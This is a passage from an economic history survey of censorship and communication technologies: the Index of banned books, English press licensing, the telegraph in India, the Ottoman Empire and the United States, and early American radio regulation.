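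Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, tested whether the lists worked. They matched 2,118 condemned authors to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650, then compared listed with unlisted authors before and after each list appeared. Before the 1544 list, an author it would name had a 2.3% chance of being in print in a given city within 500 kilometers of Paris in a given decade. The list cut that chance by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds. Effects were mostly local. Munich's 1582 list lowered the chance by 1.2 points inside Bavaria and by a statistically insignificant 0.2 points outside it. Spain's list changed little, probably because the Inquisition had already been prosecuting printers there for decades.

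Venice printed about three-quarters of Italy's books and largely ignored the pope's complaints until 1547. That year Henry VIII of England died and the emperor defeated the German Protestant princes, which left Venice short of allies while the Ottomans threatened its trade. To win over the pope, it set up a tribunal for heresy, and it later enforced the Roman Index of 1559, a list of banned books. In *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity*, Comino, Galasso and Graziano (2021) used this sudden change as a natural experiment. They classed 18 of 27 established printing firms as exposed because a larger share of what those firms had published before 1547 later appeared on such a list. Even for the exposed firms, the share averaged only about 3%.

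The two groups had followed similar trends before 1559. Afterwards the exposed firms published 6.7 fewer new editions a year than if they had kept pace with the other nine, a fall of 51%. But the other nine were rivals and may have taken some of the lost business. Compared with German and Swiss firms, which the Roman lists hardly affected, the exposed firms lost about three editions a year and their Venetian rivals gained about three. The exposed firms' output therefore fell by roughly a third, and censorship shifted business between firms as well as shrinking the trade. The three biggest firms of the 1540s were all in the exposed group, but by the 1580s the three biggest were all in the other group.

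Exposed firms also moved away from poetry, plays and fiction in Italian, and from living authors, including some who were not on any list. The rules encouraged this caution because one banned obscene books without defining obscenity, and a censor who wanted passages cut could keep a book off the market for months or years.

Both studies have a weakness. In the Venetian data, firms with many banned titles lost no more than firms with a few. Comino and colleagues suggest that this is because penalties such as excommunication did not rise with the number of offences, but the evidence would be more convincing if losses had risen with the number of banned titles. Becker and colleagues find that books by listed authors became scarcer after Venice's own list of 1549, which the government never enforced, according to Comino and colleagues. Either the list frightened printers even though it was not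 enforced, or these authors were going out of favor for some other reason that also affects the results.

The effects on cities are more doubtful. In the Holy Roman Empire, cities that printed more forbidden books attracted more people who later earned an entry in the German national biography. The link is small, roughly one extra newcomer of this kind per decade for every 800 forbidden editions, and it appears in Catholic cities but not in Protestant ones. A tolerant city council could have attracted both the books and the people. Becker and colleagues also report that cities grew faster when forbidden books made up a rising share of what they printed. But their published formula for this measure subtracts the later share from the earlier one, which would reverse the meaning of the result, so this result is best set aside.

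Censorship can also discourage people from writing books in the first place. Blasutto and de la Croix modeled this effect among scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. In their model, each generation of authors draws ideas from the previous generation's books and can produce either safe or unorthodox work. If the Church suppresses some unorthodox books, the next generation has fewer such ideas to build on and more reason to choose safe subjects. After fitting the model to records of publications and bans, they estimate that suppressing 19% of unorthodox books was enough to cut the share of unorthodox authors from 51% in 1470–1550 to 24% in 1680–1750. They also estimate that censorship lowered the average logarithm of publications per scholar by 34%, with about half of that drop due to the move to safe subjects. Italy's economic decline accounts for another 9%.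 These estimates compare the modeled Italy with a hypothetical Italy without censorship, so they depend on the model's assumptions about how ideas spread.

### The Stationers' Company and the end of licensing in England

The English Crown relied on the book trade to do much of the work of policing printing. In 1557 Queen Mary I and her husband Philip granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers, booksellers and bookbinders. The charter allowed only the Company's members and holders of royal patents to print in England. In exchange, the Company's officers searched printing houses and bookshops, seized illegal books and had offenders jailed.

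The bargain worked because the Company's members profited from it. A member who entered a title in the Company's register gained the sole right to publish it. He had his own reason to act against secret presses, since one that printed forbidden tracts might also be pirating his schoolbooks. Coşgel and colleagues, drawing on Johns, note that the Stationers sometimes defended their monopoly with violence. They could also buy off rebels. In the early 1580s John Wolfe pirated other men's best-selling titles and compared himself to Luther. The Company admitted him and gave him a share of the profits, and by 1587 he was the officer leading its raids on illegal presses.

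In England, a royal court called the Star Chamber confined printing to London and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge in 1586, which left few legal presses to watch. Parliament abolished the court in 1641, shortly before the Civil War, and the number of pamphlets rose sharply. One London bookseller, George Thomason, collected more than 20,000 pamphlets and newsbooks over the next twenty years. After the monarchy returned, the Licensing Act of 1662 required an official's approval before publication, limited printing to London, York and the two university towns, and aimed to reduce the number of master printers in London to twenty.

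The Act was temporary, and in 1695 the House of Commons refused to renew it. Members complained about the Stationers' monopoly, searches of private houses, and imported books that rotted at the customs house while merchants waited for an inspector. The philosopher John Locke, who supplied a friend in the Commons with arguments, objected that the monopoly left scholars with bad, expensive editions of the classics. Each party also feared a licenser loyal to the other. Few members argued that people had a right to print what they liked. The Commons considered a milder licensing bill, but it lapsed when the session ended. Later attempts also failed.

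A government survey in 1668 had found 26 printing houses in London. In 1724 a printer named Samuel Negus counted 75 there and 28 outside the capital. Norwich had a newspaper by 1701 and Bristol by 1702. There were about two dozen provincial papers by the early 1720s and about 35 by 1760. London was also growing richer and more literate, so the end of licensing doesn't explain all of its new presses. The effect is clearer in the provinces, where the Act had kept printing out of nearly every town.

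The end of licensing benefited printers, provincial publishers and the politicians who wrote for them. It hurt the licensers and also the Stationers, who were left with a 1710 copyright law that gave the initial right to authors, for a limited term. The government lost the power to stop a book before publication, a kind of power it would later hold over broadcasters through licences, but it could still punish the printer. Seditious libel, the crime of publishing something that brought the government into contempt, covered even true statements. Until 1792 judges usually told juries to decide only whether the defendant had published the words and what they referred to, and decided for themselves whether the words were criminal. Negus's list, drawn up for a minister, sorted London's printers by their loyalty to the king.

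From 1712 Parliament also charged newspapers a stamp duty of a halfpenny or a penny a copy, depending on their size, plus a shilling for each advertisement. *The Spectator* doubled its price to twopence and closed before the end of the year. By 1815 the duty was fourpence, which made legal newspapers too expensive for most workers. The duty made it more expensive to start a cheap publication, and it did not require censors to read the contents.

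### Printing for the government

Rulers also hired printers. *Print and Power in Early Modern Europe (1500–1800)* (Lamal, Cumby and Helmers, 2021) argues that historians have paid too much attention to dissidents and that print more often served the established order. Milan's government printed public health edicts, and in 1568 the authorities in Lyon posted printed ordinances at chosen points around the city. A printed order reached every town in the same words, which made it harder for local officials to claim they had received a different one.

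Printed forms were useful for monitoring. Some of the earliest surviving printed sheets, from the 1450s, are indulgences with blanks for the buyer's name and the date. Governments later used similar forms for passes, receipts and tax returns. When officials all have to fill in the same blanks, their superiors can compare the answers, whereas an official writing a letter can choose what to mention.

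Rulers later sponsored newspapers as well. Some seventeenth-century German newspapers depended on a local ruler's approval and patronage, and rulers founded others. In England the Crown started what became the *London Gazette* in 1665. After licensing ended, ministers paid for favorable coverage, and a parliamentary inquiry found that Robert Walpole's government had spent about £50,000 on newspapers and pamphlets in ten years.

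Even public disputes in print could be between authorities. Lamal and colleagues cite research showing that politicians and their dependents produced much of the pamphlet debate of the English Civil War. In the Dutch province of Groningen, the city's magistrates and the council of the surrounding countryside condemned each other in rival posters through the 1640s, and the printers worked for both. The volume's case studies are evidence that rulers used print in many ways, but they are weaker evidence that rulers gained more from it than their opponents did, because they are meant to correct a one-sided story.

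With print, a government could send identical orders to every province, but they still travelled no faster than a horse or a ship.

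## The telegraph in British India and the United States

The electric telegraph let messages travel faster than anyone could carry them. An operator tapped a key to send pulses of current along a wire, and another, perhaps hundreds of miles away, wrote them down as letters. When President William Henry Harrison died in Washington in 1841, the news took five days to reach newspaper readers in Cleveland and nine to reach those in St. Louis. Samuel Morse opened the first American line, about 40 miles long, between Washington and Baltimore in May 1844. By 1850 the United States had 12,000 miles of line, and daily papers in most large cities could print Washington news almost at once.

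A telegraph was harder to start than a printing shop and easier to control. A single press could serve a town, but a wire between two towns helped only people with business in both, so a serious newcomer had to build a network. Poles and wire were fairly cheap on land, but undersea cables were very expensive. Operators had to read each message to send it, so a government could monitor messages by putting a censor in a telegraph office, which was much less work than searching for secret presses. However, anyone with an axe could cut a wire.

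### British India

The East India Company, which governed much of India for Britain, began building telegraph lines between the main cities in 1853. The governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, wrote a year later that his government had exchanged messages between Calcutta and Bombay in less than a day, when the same exchange would once have taken a month.

In May 1857 Indian soldiers in the Company's army mutinied near Delhi and seized the city. Telegraph clerks there warned the Punjab, to the northwest, and British officers in Lahore disarmed their Indian regiments two days later. Headrick quotes a British official who said afterwards that "The Electric Telegraph has saved India", and a correspondent of *The Times* who thought the British commander would have lost half the effect of his force without it. Both men were on the winning side, and neither could test his claim. The rebels tore down long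 stretches of wire, and the British also had reinforcements and many loyal Indian troops. Headrick thinks the rebellion failed largely because it did not spread beyond northern India. The telegraph probably helped to contain it by carrying warnings ahead of the rebels, but nobody can say whether the British would have lost without the telegraph.

London could do little to direct the fighting, because news of the outbreak took forty days to arrive. The government quickly signed a contract for a cable through the Red Sea, but the crew laid it too tightly over the rocky seabed and it broke before carrying any messages.

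| Route between Britain and India | Time one way |
|---|---|
| Sailing ship around Africa, until the 1830s | 4 to 6 months |
| Steamers by way of Egypt, 1858 | 4 to 6 weeks |
| Telegraph through Russia and Persia, 1860s | about 17 days |
| Telegraph through the Ottoman Empire, 1865 | about 6 days |
| British undersea cable, 1870 | about 6 hours |
| British undersea cable, around 1900 | 1 to 2 hours |

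Steamships had already cut more days from the time messages took between Britain and India than the telegraph would, but only the telegraph was fast enough for ministers in London to take part in a decision before it was made. The 1870 cable was also entirely under British control. On the earlier land lines, foreign clerks who knew little English had garbled the messages and could have read them.

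Earlier empires had reserved their fastest communications for the state. Persian kings and Roman emperors had relays of official couriers, and from the 1790s France had a chain of signal towers that only the government could use. Britain could not afford to reserve its cables in this way. A cable costs about the same to lay whether it carries ten messages a day or a thousand, and the government sent far too few to cover that cost. The cable companies therefore sold their service to shipping firms, traders and news agencies from the start. Few individuals could afford it. In 1865 a twenty-word telegram to India cost £2 17s, more than a week's pay for most British workers.

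The news agency Reuters benefited greatly from this arrangement. It opened an office in Bombay in 1866, and by the early twentieth century it handled almost all the news between India and the rest of the world. The British government paid it a special subsidy to supply the India Office in London with news and to distribute the office's press releases. Reuters also bought the two independent news agencies in India. Its network ran outward from London and carried very little traffic directly between colonies, so an Indian editor who wanted news of South Africa usually got a version that had passed through London. This concentrated power over news in one company with close ties to the government.

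Inside India the telegraph was much cheaper. A sixteen-word message cost one rupee, which the Indian middle class could afford, and by 1900 there were 4,949 telegraph offices. Nationalists used the telegraph too. In 1904 the Viceroy, Lord Curzon, announced a plan to divide the province of Bengal, and opponents there called for a boycott of British goods. The government had recently lowered the rates for press telegrams, which helped newspapers carry reports of the boycott to the rest of India. The telegraph also brought news of Japan's victories over Russia in 1905. The British government was pleased because Japan was its ally, but many educated Indians were excited to see an Asian country beat a European one.

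The government responded with press laws. By 1919 it had fined 350 presses and 300 newspapers and prevented another 200 presses and 130 newspapers from starting. Headrick argues that this came too late, because there were too many small presses for the censors to follow and many of the government's Indian employees sympathized with the nationalists. The state also depended on the people who ran its telegraph. In 1908 the operators went on strike and used the telegraph to spread the strike across India and Burma. The government gave in to its European and mixed-race operators and dismissed many of the Indian clerks and laborers. During the Second World War the nationalists cut the wires and sent their own messages by courier and secretly printed leaflets.

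Headrick concludes that the communications Britain built to hold India eventually undermined its rule. He makes a good case that an all-India movement would have been very hard to organize without them. The telegraph's share in this is less clear, because he also credits the post, railways, newspapers and telephone. The post probably reached far more people than the telegraph, with 12,970 offices in 1900 and letters that cost half an anna, a thirty-second of a rupee. The timing also fits the argument poorly. Britain kept India for 77 years after the cable opened, and most of its African colonies, where telegraph networks were much thinner, became independent within about twenty years of India. Better communications may have influenced the form the independence movement took more than when it succeeded.

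### Ceylon and the Ottoman Empire

Fletcher found that the telegraph changed Ceylon's administration rather little, although part of the usual story is that it tightened imperial control in the first place. He had begun with the hypothesis that fast messages would centralize the Empire and weaken its governors. He examined messages between Ceylon and London and between the governor and his regional officials, and he looked closely at emergencies, when speed should have mattered most. These included a cholera outbreak in 1877, a riot in 1883 and the collapse of the island's main bank.

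His study is stronger evidence about administration than the boasts of British officials, because it draws on the messages they actually sent. But the amount of telegraph traffic may understate the telegraph's effect. A governor who knows that London can overrule him by tomorrow may avoid doing anything that would provoke a telegram, and the archive would not record his caution. Ceylon was also small and fairly peaceful, so the telegraph may have mattered much less there in an ordinary year than in northern India in 1857.

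The Ottoman Empire was slow to print in Turkish, but it had a working telegraph by 1855, about a decade after Morse's. Coşgel and colleagues' explanation of the delay in printing would predict this difference, since a state telegraph helped the sultan collect taxes and send orders without weakening the scholars who vouched for him. Sultan Abdülhamid II, who reigned from 1876 to 1909, dealt directly with provincial officials through a telegraph office in his palace. His subjects could use the telegraph too, and some wired him complaints about their governors, which gave him a second source of information on the governors' conduct.

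The telegraph also helped to end his personal rule. In July 1908, rebellious army officers and their supporters in Macedonia flooded the palace with telegrams demanding that he restore the constitution he had suspended thirty years earlier. He gave way within days. The rebels also had soldiers, but the telegraph let scattered garrisons show him that they were acting together.

### Faster news and American voters

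Most Americans in the 1840s lived in the countryside, far from any telegraph office, and got their news from small weekly papers that could not afford telegrams. Telegraphed news reached them indirectly, through the mail. The Postal Service Act of 1792 let newspaper editors mail copies of their papers to one another for free, and small-town editors filled their pages with items copied from the city papers they received. The act also set low postage rates for subscribers, at 1 cent for up to 100 miles and 1.5 cents beyond that, when a letter cost between 6 and 25 cents.

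Once a city daily had a telegraph line to Washington, every weekly that copied from it got its news sooner. *The Boon's Lick Times* was published in Fayette, Missouri, which had no telegraph and was 120 miles from St. Louis. The delay in the paper's Washington news still fell by ten days between 1847 and 1848, as the telegraph reached St. Louis.

This indirect effect lets researchers test whether faster news changed politics. For the elections of 1840 and 1844, each county's distance from fresh Washington news is its distance from Washington. For 1848 and 1852, it is the distance to the nearest daily newspaper with a telegraph connection to the capital. A line to St. Louis therefore brought all the counties around it closer to Washington news, whether or not they had done anything to attract a telegraph company. Counties that came 260 miles closer had about 3.2 percentage points higher turnout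 in presidential elections than other counties in the same state.

Telegraph companies built lines where business was good, and turnout might have been rising in those places anyway. But the result holds for counties more than 50 miles from any line, and the counties that later gained most from the telegraph did not have a different turnout trend between 1840 and 1844. Faster news also had a larger effect in counties that already had a newspaper. The effect was no larger in counties that had only other kinds of periodical, as one would expect if the news itself was responsible.

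National turnout fell over these years, from about 80% in 1840 to about 70% in 1852. If the estimate is right, turnout would have fallen further in places the faster news did not reach.

Small-town papers also printed more national news and slightly less local news. In 102 weeklies from the 1840s, each 100-mile reduction in the distance to telegraphed news was associated with about 5% more mentions of Congress, about 10% more mentions of slavery, and about 4% fewer mentions of the paper's own town.

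No one clearly lost power as a result. The parties' shares of the vote hardly changed, and congressmen did not vote differently or introduce more bills when their constituents got faster news. More of the people who were already allowed to vote, nearly all of them white men, did so, but the evidence does not show that this gave them more control over what the government did.

### Washington and its distant officials

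The federal government had its own reasons to want faster communication. In the early nineteenth century it struggled to supervise customs collectors and land agents. Inspectors visited each land office about once a year, which left agents plenty of time to hide fraud. One customs collector in New York took more than $1 million in embezzled money and bribes between 1829 and 1838. Presidents and department heads tried to protect themselves by appointing people they trusted, often friends or party allies. The next president replaced many of them with people he trusted.

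Mastrorocco and Teso (2023), in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, tested whether easier monitoring changed this arrangement. They digitized the government's published lists of its employees from 1817 to 1905, leaving out the Post Office, and identified who held which job in which county. To study the telegraph, they compared counties between 1839 and 1853. More telegraph stations did not make a county more likely to have a federal office. But in counties that already had one, each additional station was associated with about 8% more clerks and a 2.7-percentage-point higher chance that at least one employee was a manager. The share of staff who left within two years was 4.6 percentage points lower, against an average of about 52%.

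Mastrorocco and Teso acknowledge that this is weaker evidence than their results for railroads. A telegraph office connected a town to Washington and to every other city on the network at the same speed, so it is impossible to separate the effects of closer contact with the capital from those of closer contact with everywhere else. A busy port might also have gained both a telegraph station and more customs clerks because its trade was growing.

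Railroads help separate the effect of a shorter journey to Washington from the effect of trade. Two Ohio counties, Adams and Medina, had no track built within their borders between 1840 and 1860, and railroads elsewhere improved their access to markets by almost the same amount. But in the 1840s the journey to Washington became 20% shorter from Medina and only 4% shorter from Adams, while in the 1850s it shortened more from Adams. If federal offices followed these differences in travel, trade is unlikely to be the reason.

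*State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* (Mastrorocco and Teso 2026), the version published three years later, bases its argument on railroads. According to its estimates, halving a county's travel time to Washington raised the chance of a federal presence there by about 8 percentage points, compared with an average of 31%. Shorter journeys to New York, Chicago or other big cities had no such effect. Among counties that had federal staff, halving the travel time to Washington raised the chance of having a manager there by nearly 10 points, even with the number of staff held constant. It also reduced turnover among managers and clerks by 7 or 8 points.

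Other results suggest that monitoring was replacing personal trust. The effect on federal presence was large for tax collection, where a dishonest official could profit, and absent for the army and navy departments. Colleagues in better-connected offices were less likely to share a surname, a rough sign of family hiring. After the Civil War, when Washington had reason to distrust people from the former Confederate states, better-connected counties employed more of them. This pattern did not exist before the war.

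The finding that better connections led to more local managers seems to conflict with what Bloom and colleagues found in modern factories, where data intranets reduced plant managers' autonomy. The difference may lie in the problem headquarters was trying to solve. Mastrorocco and Teso think officials in nineteenth-century Washington had less need to help local staff with hard questions than to stop them from stealing.

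However, they measure delegation by job title, and the records do not show what these managers could decide without asking. The managers were also not independent, because Washington could still dismiss them. On the whole, the federal government became stronger in the places it could reach more easily. The telegraph probably contributed to this, but the good evidence is about the effect of trains.

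### The women's crusade against saloons

Networks that helped Washington watch its officials also helped people who couldn't vote. In December 1873, when only Wyoming and Utah let women vote, women in Fredonia, New York, marched on the town's liquor sellers and demanded that they close. Within eight months almost 150,000 women had joined similar protests in 29 states, praying and singing inside saloons until the owners agreed to close or the protesters gave up.

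García-Jimeno, Iglesias and Yildirim (2022), in *Information Networks and Collective Action*, traced how the movement spread among 15,971 towns. The simple counts suggest that railroads mattered more than telegraphs. Protests or related meetings took place in 2.2% of towns with neither, 2.4% with only a telegraph, 6.4% with only a railroad and 8% with both. But neighboring towns may protest at the same time because they have the same churches and drinking problems, not because one influenced the other.

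To get around this, García-Jimeno and colleagues used 471 railroad accidents during the months of protest. An accident could temporarily cut a town off from visiting speakers and out-of-town newspapers, which made a protest there less likely for reasons unrelated to local feeling about drink. The researchers found that towns linked to the affected town by rail or wire then became less likely to protest as well. During the weeks when the crusade spread fastest, one more protest among a town's rail neighbors made a protest there about six times as likely in the next ten days. The estimates for telegraph links were even larger.

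The two technologies worked best together. After a protest nearby, towns with both a railroad and a telegraph were 10 percentage points more likely to hold their own within two weeks than towns with only one of the two. People could get news or summon a speaker by telegraph, but the speaker had to come by train. Mother Stewart, one of the movement's leaders, recalled getting an urgent telegram from protesters in Bucyrus, Ohio, at noon and leaving on the one o'clock train.

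The exact sizes of these effects depend on some guesswork. The accident reports do not say how long each line stayed closed, so García-Jimeno and colleagues assumed seven days and a radius of 50 kilometers, though other radii gave similar results. Also, only 122 towns had a telegraph but no railroad, and just three of them joined the crusade.

The women could now act together across hundreds of towns, but they mostly failed to keep the saloons shut. In Ohio, where the protests were most common, the party opposed to temperance made large gains in the 1874 elections, possibly because male voters resented the crusade. The lasting result was the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, founded that year, which later campaigned for Prohibition and for women's right to vote. Both became part of the Constitution more than forty years later.

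### Western Union and the Associated Press

Western Union owned nearly all the wires these protesters used. In the late 1840s dozens of firms had competed to build lines, but a message that crossed several firms' networks had to be paid for and sent again at each junction, with a new chance of error each time. A company with lines everywhere could offer faster and more reliable service, and each town it added made the network more useful to its existing customers. This network effect encouraged mergers. In 1866 Western Union bought its last two large rivals, which gave it about 37,000 miles of routes and 2,250 offices. García-Jimeno and colleagues estimate that it had more than 90% of the market in 1873 and 1874.

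Anyone with enough money could still build a telegraph network, but the most profitable thing to do with it was often to sell it to Western Union. The financier Jay Gould built two rival networks, one after the other, and Western Union bought both. The second purchase, in 1881, left Gould in control of Western Union.

Control of news became concentrated in a similar way. New York newspapers had formed the Associated Press in the 1840s to share the cost of telegrams, and regional groups joined later. After the Civil War, Western Union agreed to carry reports only for papers that belonged to the Associated Press, and the Associated Press agreed to use only Western Union's lines. Existing members could usually keep a competitor in their city from joining, so buying a press was no longer enough to start a successful daily. In the late 1860s the journalist Henry George tried to get wire news for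 a new San Francisco paper, and the Associated Press turned him down. He set up his own service from the East, but Western Union raised its price and the service failed. George spent much of his later career calling for public ownership of the telegraph.

The system that brought Washington news to more voters also let a small group of publishers decide which papers could compete. A town with three newspapers might still get all its distant news from one set of dispatches.

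It is harder to establish whether the two organizations used this power to influence elections. The best-known case is the 1876 presidential election, in which the Republican Rutherford Hayes narrowly beat the Democrat Samuel Tilden after months of dispute over the count. William Henry Smith, who ran the western branch of the Associated Press, was a close friend of Hayes. He promoted Hayes's candidacy and passed him political intelligence, and Hayes later appointed him collector of customs in Chicago. Some historians also believe that Western Union secretly showed Democratic telegrams to the Republicans during the dispute. The evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence of Smith's friendship with Hayes, and nobody has measured whether slanted dispatches changed any votes.

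A later episode is better documented. Congressional committees investigating the election demanded the parties' telegrams, and Western Union, after resisting, handed over about 30,000. Republicans kept back several hundred coded messages sent by Democrats. In 1878 the *New York Tribune*, a Republican paper, deciphered and published them, revealing that Tilden's associates had discussed buying electoral votes. The danger in this case came more from the company's files than from its politics, because one firm held copies of both parties' private messages and anyone who could force it to hand them over could read a rival's plans.

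### Why Congress left the telegraph in private hands

The United States could have had a public telegraph. Congress paid $30,000 for Morse's first line, and he offered to sell the government his invention because he believed that only the state should own something so powerful. The Post Office ran the line, but in the first six months of charging customers it took in about $400 and spent more than $3,000. The postmaster general, Cave Johnson, doubted that the telegraph would ever pay for itself, though he warned against leaving it to private owners. Congress, which was soon paying for a war with Mexico, declined to extend the line, and private investors took it over.

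By the time Johnson's doubts had clearly proved wrong, the government would have had to buy out a large company. An 1866 law let telegraph companies build along public roads and across federal land if they agreed to let the government buy their lines after five years, at a price set by appraisers. Britain nationalized its domestic telegraphs in 1870, and President Ulysses Grant recommended that the United States do the same. Over the following decades Congress considered dozens of telegraph bills but passed none of them. Some would have had the government buy Western Union's lines, and others would have had the Post Office build its own or hire a private firm to run a cheaper service.

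Western Union worked hard to defeat proposals for a public telegraph. It gave members of Congress and other officials passes to send telegrams for free, and in 1873 its president told shareholders that the passes had saved the company many times what they cost. Newspapers in the Associated Press had little reason to support a public telegraph, because it would have carried their competitors' news on equal terms.

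There were also honest arguments against the idea. Britain had paid much more for its telegraph companies than planned, and its public service struggled to cover its costs. Few American households ever sent telegrams, so a subsidy would have gone mainly to businesses and newspapers. Many congressmen also feared that a governing party might abuse its control over thousands of new jobs and its access to everyone's messages. The quarrel over the 1876 telegrams made this fear reasonable, although private ownership had not kept those messages secret either.

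The US government finally took control of the wires in the summer of 1918, during the First World War. The Post Office ran them for a year and raised telegraph rates by 20%. Congress then returned the wires to their owners.

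## Radio in the United States: from amateurs to national networks

When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the government seized the commercial radio stations and ordered amateurs off the air. It took over the telegraph more than a year later. Radio was then used mostly as a wireless telegraph, and more than 13,000 Americans held amateur licences that let them send as well as receive. Twenty years later most families owned a radio that could only receive, and nearly all the strongest stations carried programs from two New York companies.

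### From amateurs to RCA

A teenager could build an early radio transmitter from cheap parts and reach other people without a wire. But nearby transmitters using the same frequency drowned each other out. The Navy complained that hobbyists were blocking its messages, and Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912 a few months after the *Titanic* sank. The act required every sender to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce and limited amateurs to wavelengths of 200 meters or less. Engineers thought these wavelengths were useless over long distances, but amateurs used them to talk across the Atlantic in the 1920s.

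Manufacturers, meanwhile, were blocking one another because each held patents the others needed. During the war the government let its suppliers use any patent, and owners who objected could only claim damages, according to the FCC's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941). In 1919 General Electric was negotiating to sell the British company Marconi exclusive rights to an important long-distance transmitter, but an American admiral objected. General Electric instead set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which absorbed Marconi's American branch. By 1921 RCA and its partners had divided the industry. General Electric and Westinghouse would make receivers, RCA would sell them, and the telephone company AT&T would make transmitters.

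The partners had expected to make money from messages between ships and continents. But in November 1920 Westinghouse began regular broadcasts from Pittsburgh to help sell receivers, and within about two years more than 500 stations were on the air. RCA's sales of receivers rose from about $1.5 million in 1921 to $50 million in 1924. Colleges, churches, newspapers and department stores all opened stations. *An Almost Incredible Absurdity for a Democracy* (McChesney, 1991) reports that nonprofit groups ran more than 200 stations in 1925, about two-fifths of the total. Most commercial owners wanted publicity for their main business and didn't expect the station itself to make a profit.

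Amateurs had little part in this boom, because in January 1922 the Commerce Department forbade them to broadcast music, news or speeches. They could still talk to one another, and their numbers kept growing, to about 45,000 by the mid-1930s.

### Sharing one program among many stations

Listeners liked famous performers, who were expensive. Suppose an hour with a good orchestra costs $5,000, and sending it by wire costs $100 for each station that carries it. A station that hires the orchestra on its own pays $5,000. If fifty stations share the program, each pays $200. Sharing would save money even if the airwaves had room for a million stations without interference. Newspapers had shared Associated Press dispatches for the same reason.

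AT&T owned the best wires for linking stations, its long-distance telephone lines. It used them to connect its New York station, WEAF, to others, and by the end of 1925 it had a network of 15 stations. It refused to lease the lines to RCA, which had to use telegraph wires that carried music badly. In 1926 AT&T left broadcasting and sold WEAF and the network to RCA. RCA put them into a new subsidiary, the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), which leased AT&T's lines from then on. A rival, the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS), started in 1927.

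The counts below come from McChesney for the nonprofit stations and from the FCC for the networks.

| Type of station | Earlier number | Later number |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed amateurs | over 13,000 (1917) | about 45,000 (mid-1930s) |
| College and university broadcasters | about 100 (1927) | fewer than 50 (1930) |
| All nonprofit broadcasters | about 200 (1927) | fewer than 70 (1933) |
| NBC network | 19 (1926) | 214 (1940) |
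| CBS network | 16 (1927) | 121 (1940) |

The networks' position was stronger than these numbers show. At the end of 1938, NBC and CBS had about 40% of the country's commercial stations but more than 85% of its nighttime transmitting power. With each network counted as a single participant, the Herfindahl index for that power was about 0.4, roughly what it would be if two or three companies had equal shares.

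The main obstacle for a new network was finding stations, rather than paying for equipment. NBC and CBS together owned about $9.3 million of broadcasting property in 1938 and earned about the same amount that year. The Mutual network, founded in 1934, had 107 affiliates by 1938, but NBC and CBS had already signed 50 of the 52 stations in the most powerful class, and the other two were part-owners of Mutual. Mutual sold about 2% of the industry's airtime.

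The networks' contracts with stations kept this arrangement in place. From 1936 the standard NBC or CBS contract bound a station for five years but the network for only one, and stopped the station from joining another national network. CBS could also claim almost any hour of an affiliate's day for a sponsored program. The FCC called the affiliates "mere adjuncts" of the two networks, though the networks did not own most of them. Stations signed because remaining unaffiliated looked worse. In 1938 the 327 affiliates that the networks did not own or operate made $9.7 million between them, while 310 unaffiliated stations lost a total of $149,107. The affiliates also tended to have stronger signals and better markets, so the network programs account for only part of that gap.

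### The Radio Act of 1927 and General Order 40

Congress had not anticipated broadcasting when it passed the 1912 Act. Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, assigned frequencies and hours to stations until a federal court ruled in 1926 that he had no authority to do so. About 200 new stations then came on the air, existing ones changed frequency as they liked, and total transmitting power rose by 75%.

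Congress responded with the Radio Act of 1927, which created the Federal Radio Commission and told it to license stations according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", a standard the Act did not define. In August 1928 the Commission issued General Order 40, which moved almost every station to a new frequency. It reserved 40 of the 90 available channels as clear channels, each for a single high-power station nationwide. The remaining 600 or so stations had to share the other 50 channels at lower power, often by broadcasting at different times of day.

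Licences lasted three months, and anyone could challenge a station for its frequency. The Commission usually split the hours between the rivals and gave more of them to the one it preferred. A college station that lost its evening hours found it harder to raise money, which made it look weaker at the next hearing. Education by Radio (1933), a bulletin published by supporters of educational stations, describes how WCAJ, a college station in Nebraska, had a long dispute with the commercial station WOW and had to argue with the Commission even to keep its 500 watts of power.

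The Commission defended its preference for commercial stations by saying that a broadcaster seeking profit would offer whatever the public wanted. It called educational and religious broadcasters "propaganda" stations because each had a viewpoint to spread, and said there were too few channels for all of them. By 1931 the two networks had 30% of stations. McChesney puts their share of American broadcasting at nearly 70% after adjusting for broadcast hours and transmitter power. By 1934 nonprofit stations had 2% of airtime.

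### Scarcity, property rights and lobbying

The usual defense of licensing is that the spectrum, the range of usable radio frequencies, is limited. This was a real problem in the 1920s. At night, signals in the broadcast band bounce off the upper atmosphere and can spoil reception hundreds of miles away, so a station could cause interference over a much larger area than it served. But the economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1959 that land is limited too, and governments usually define property in land and let people trade it instead of choosing who may own a farm.

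Hazlett (1987) argues in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* that preventing interference requires someone to define exclusive rights to frequencies, but does not require the government to choose who broadcasts. An Illinois court had already begun to define such rights in November 1926, when a judge ordered a newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from the *Chicago Tribune*'s station, which had been using its frequency for longer. Hazlett (1998) argues in *Oak Leaves and the Origins of the 1927 Radio Act* that Congress acted to stop this kind of ownership from taking hold. In his account, established broadcasters gained protection from new competitors, and politicians gained influence over broadcasters.

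Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, agree that Congress knew about the property option but think it had a better reason to reject it. Many members warned that a few rich companies would buy up the frequencies and decide what Americans heard. One congressman observed that people could still start new newspapers if a trust bought all the existing ones, but nobody could start new stations once the frequencies ran out. Self-interested politicians might have said the same things in public, so the speeches are not conclusive. But the Act also barred foreigners from holding licenses, which is hard to explain as a favor to the industry because it left established broadcasters with fewer potential buyers for their stations.

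If Congress did want to prevent concentration, the law failed badly. Within a few years the networks owned or had signed all but three of the 40 clear-channel stations. Congress still re-enacted the law in 1934. Hazlett (2014), in *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, treats that decision as important evidence of what Congress had wanted from the start.

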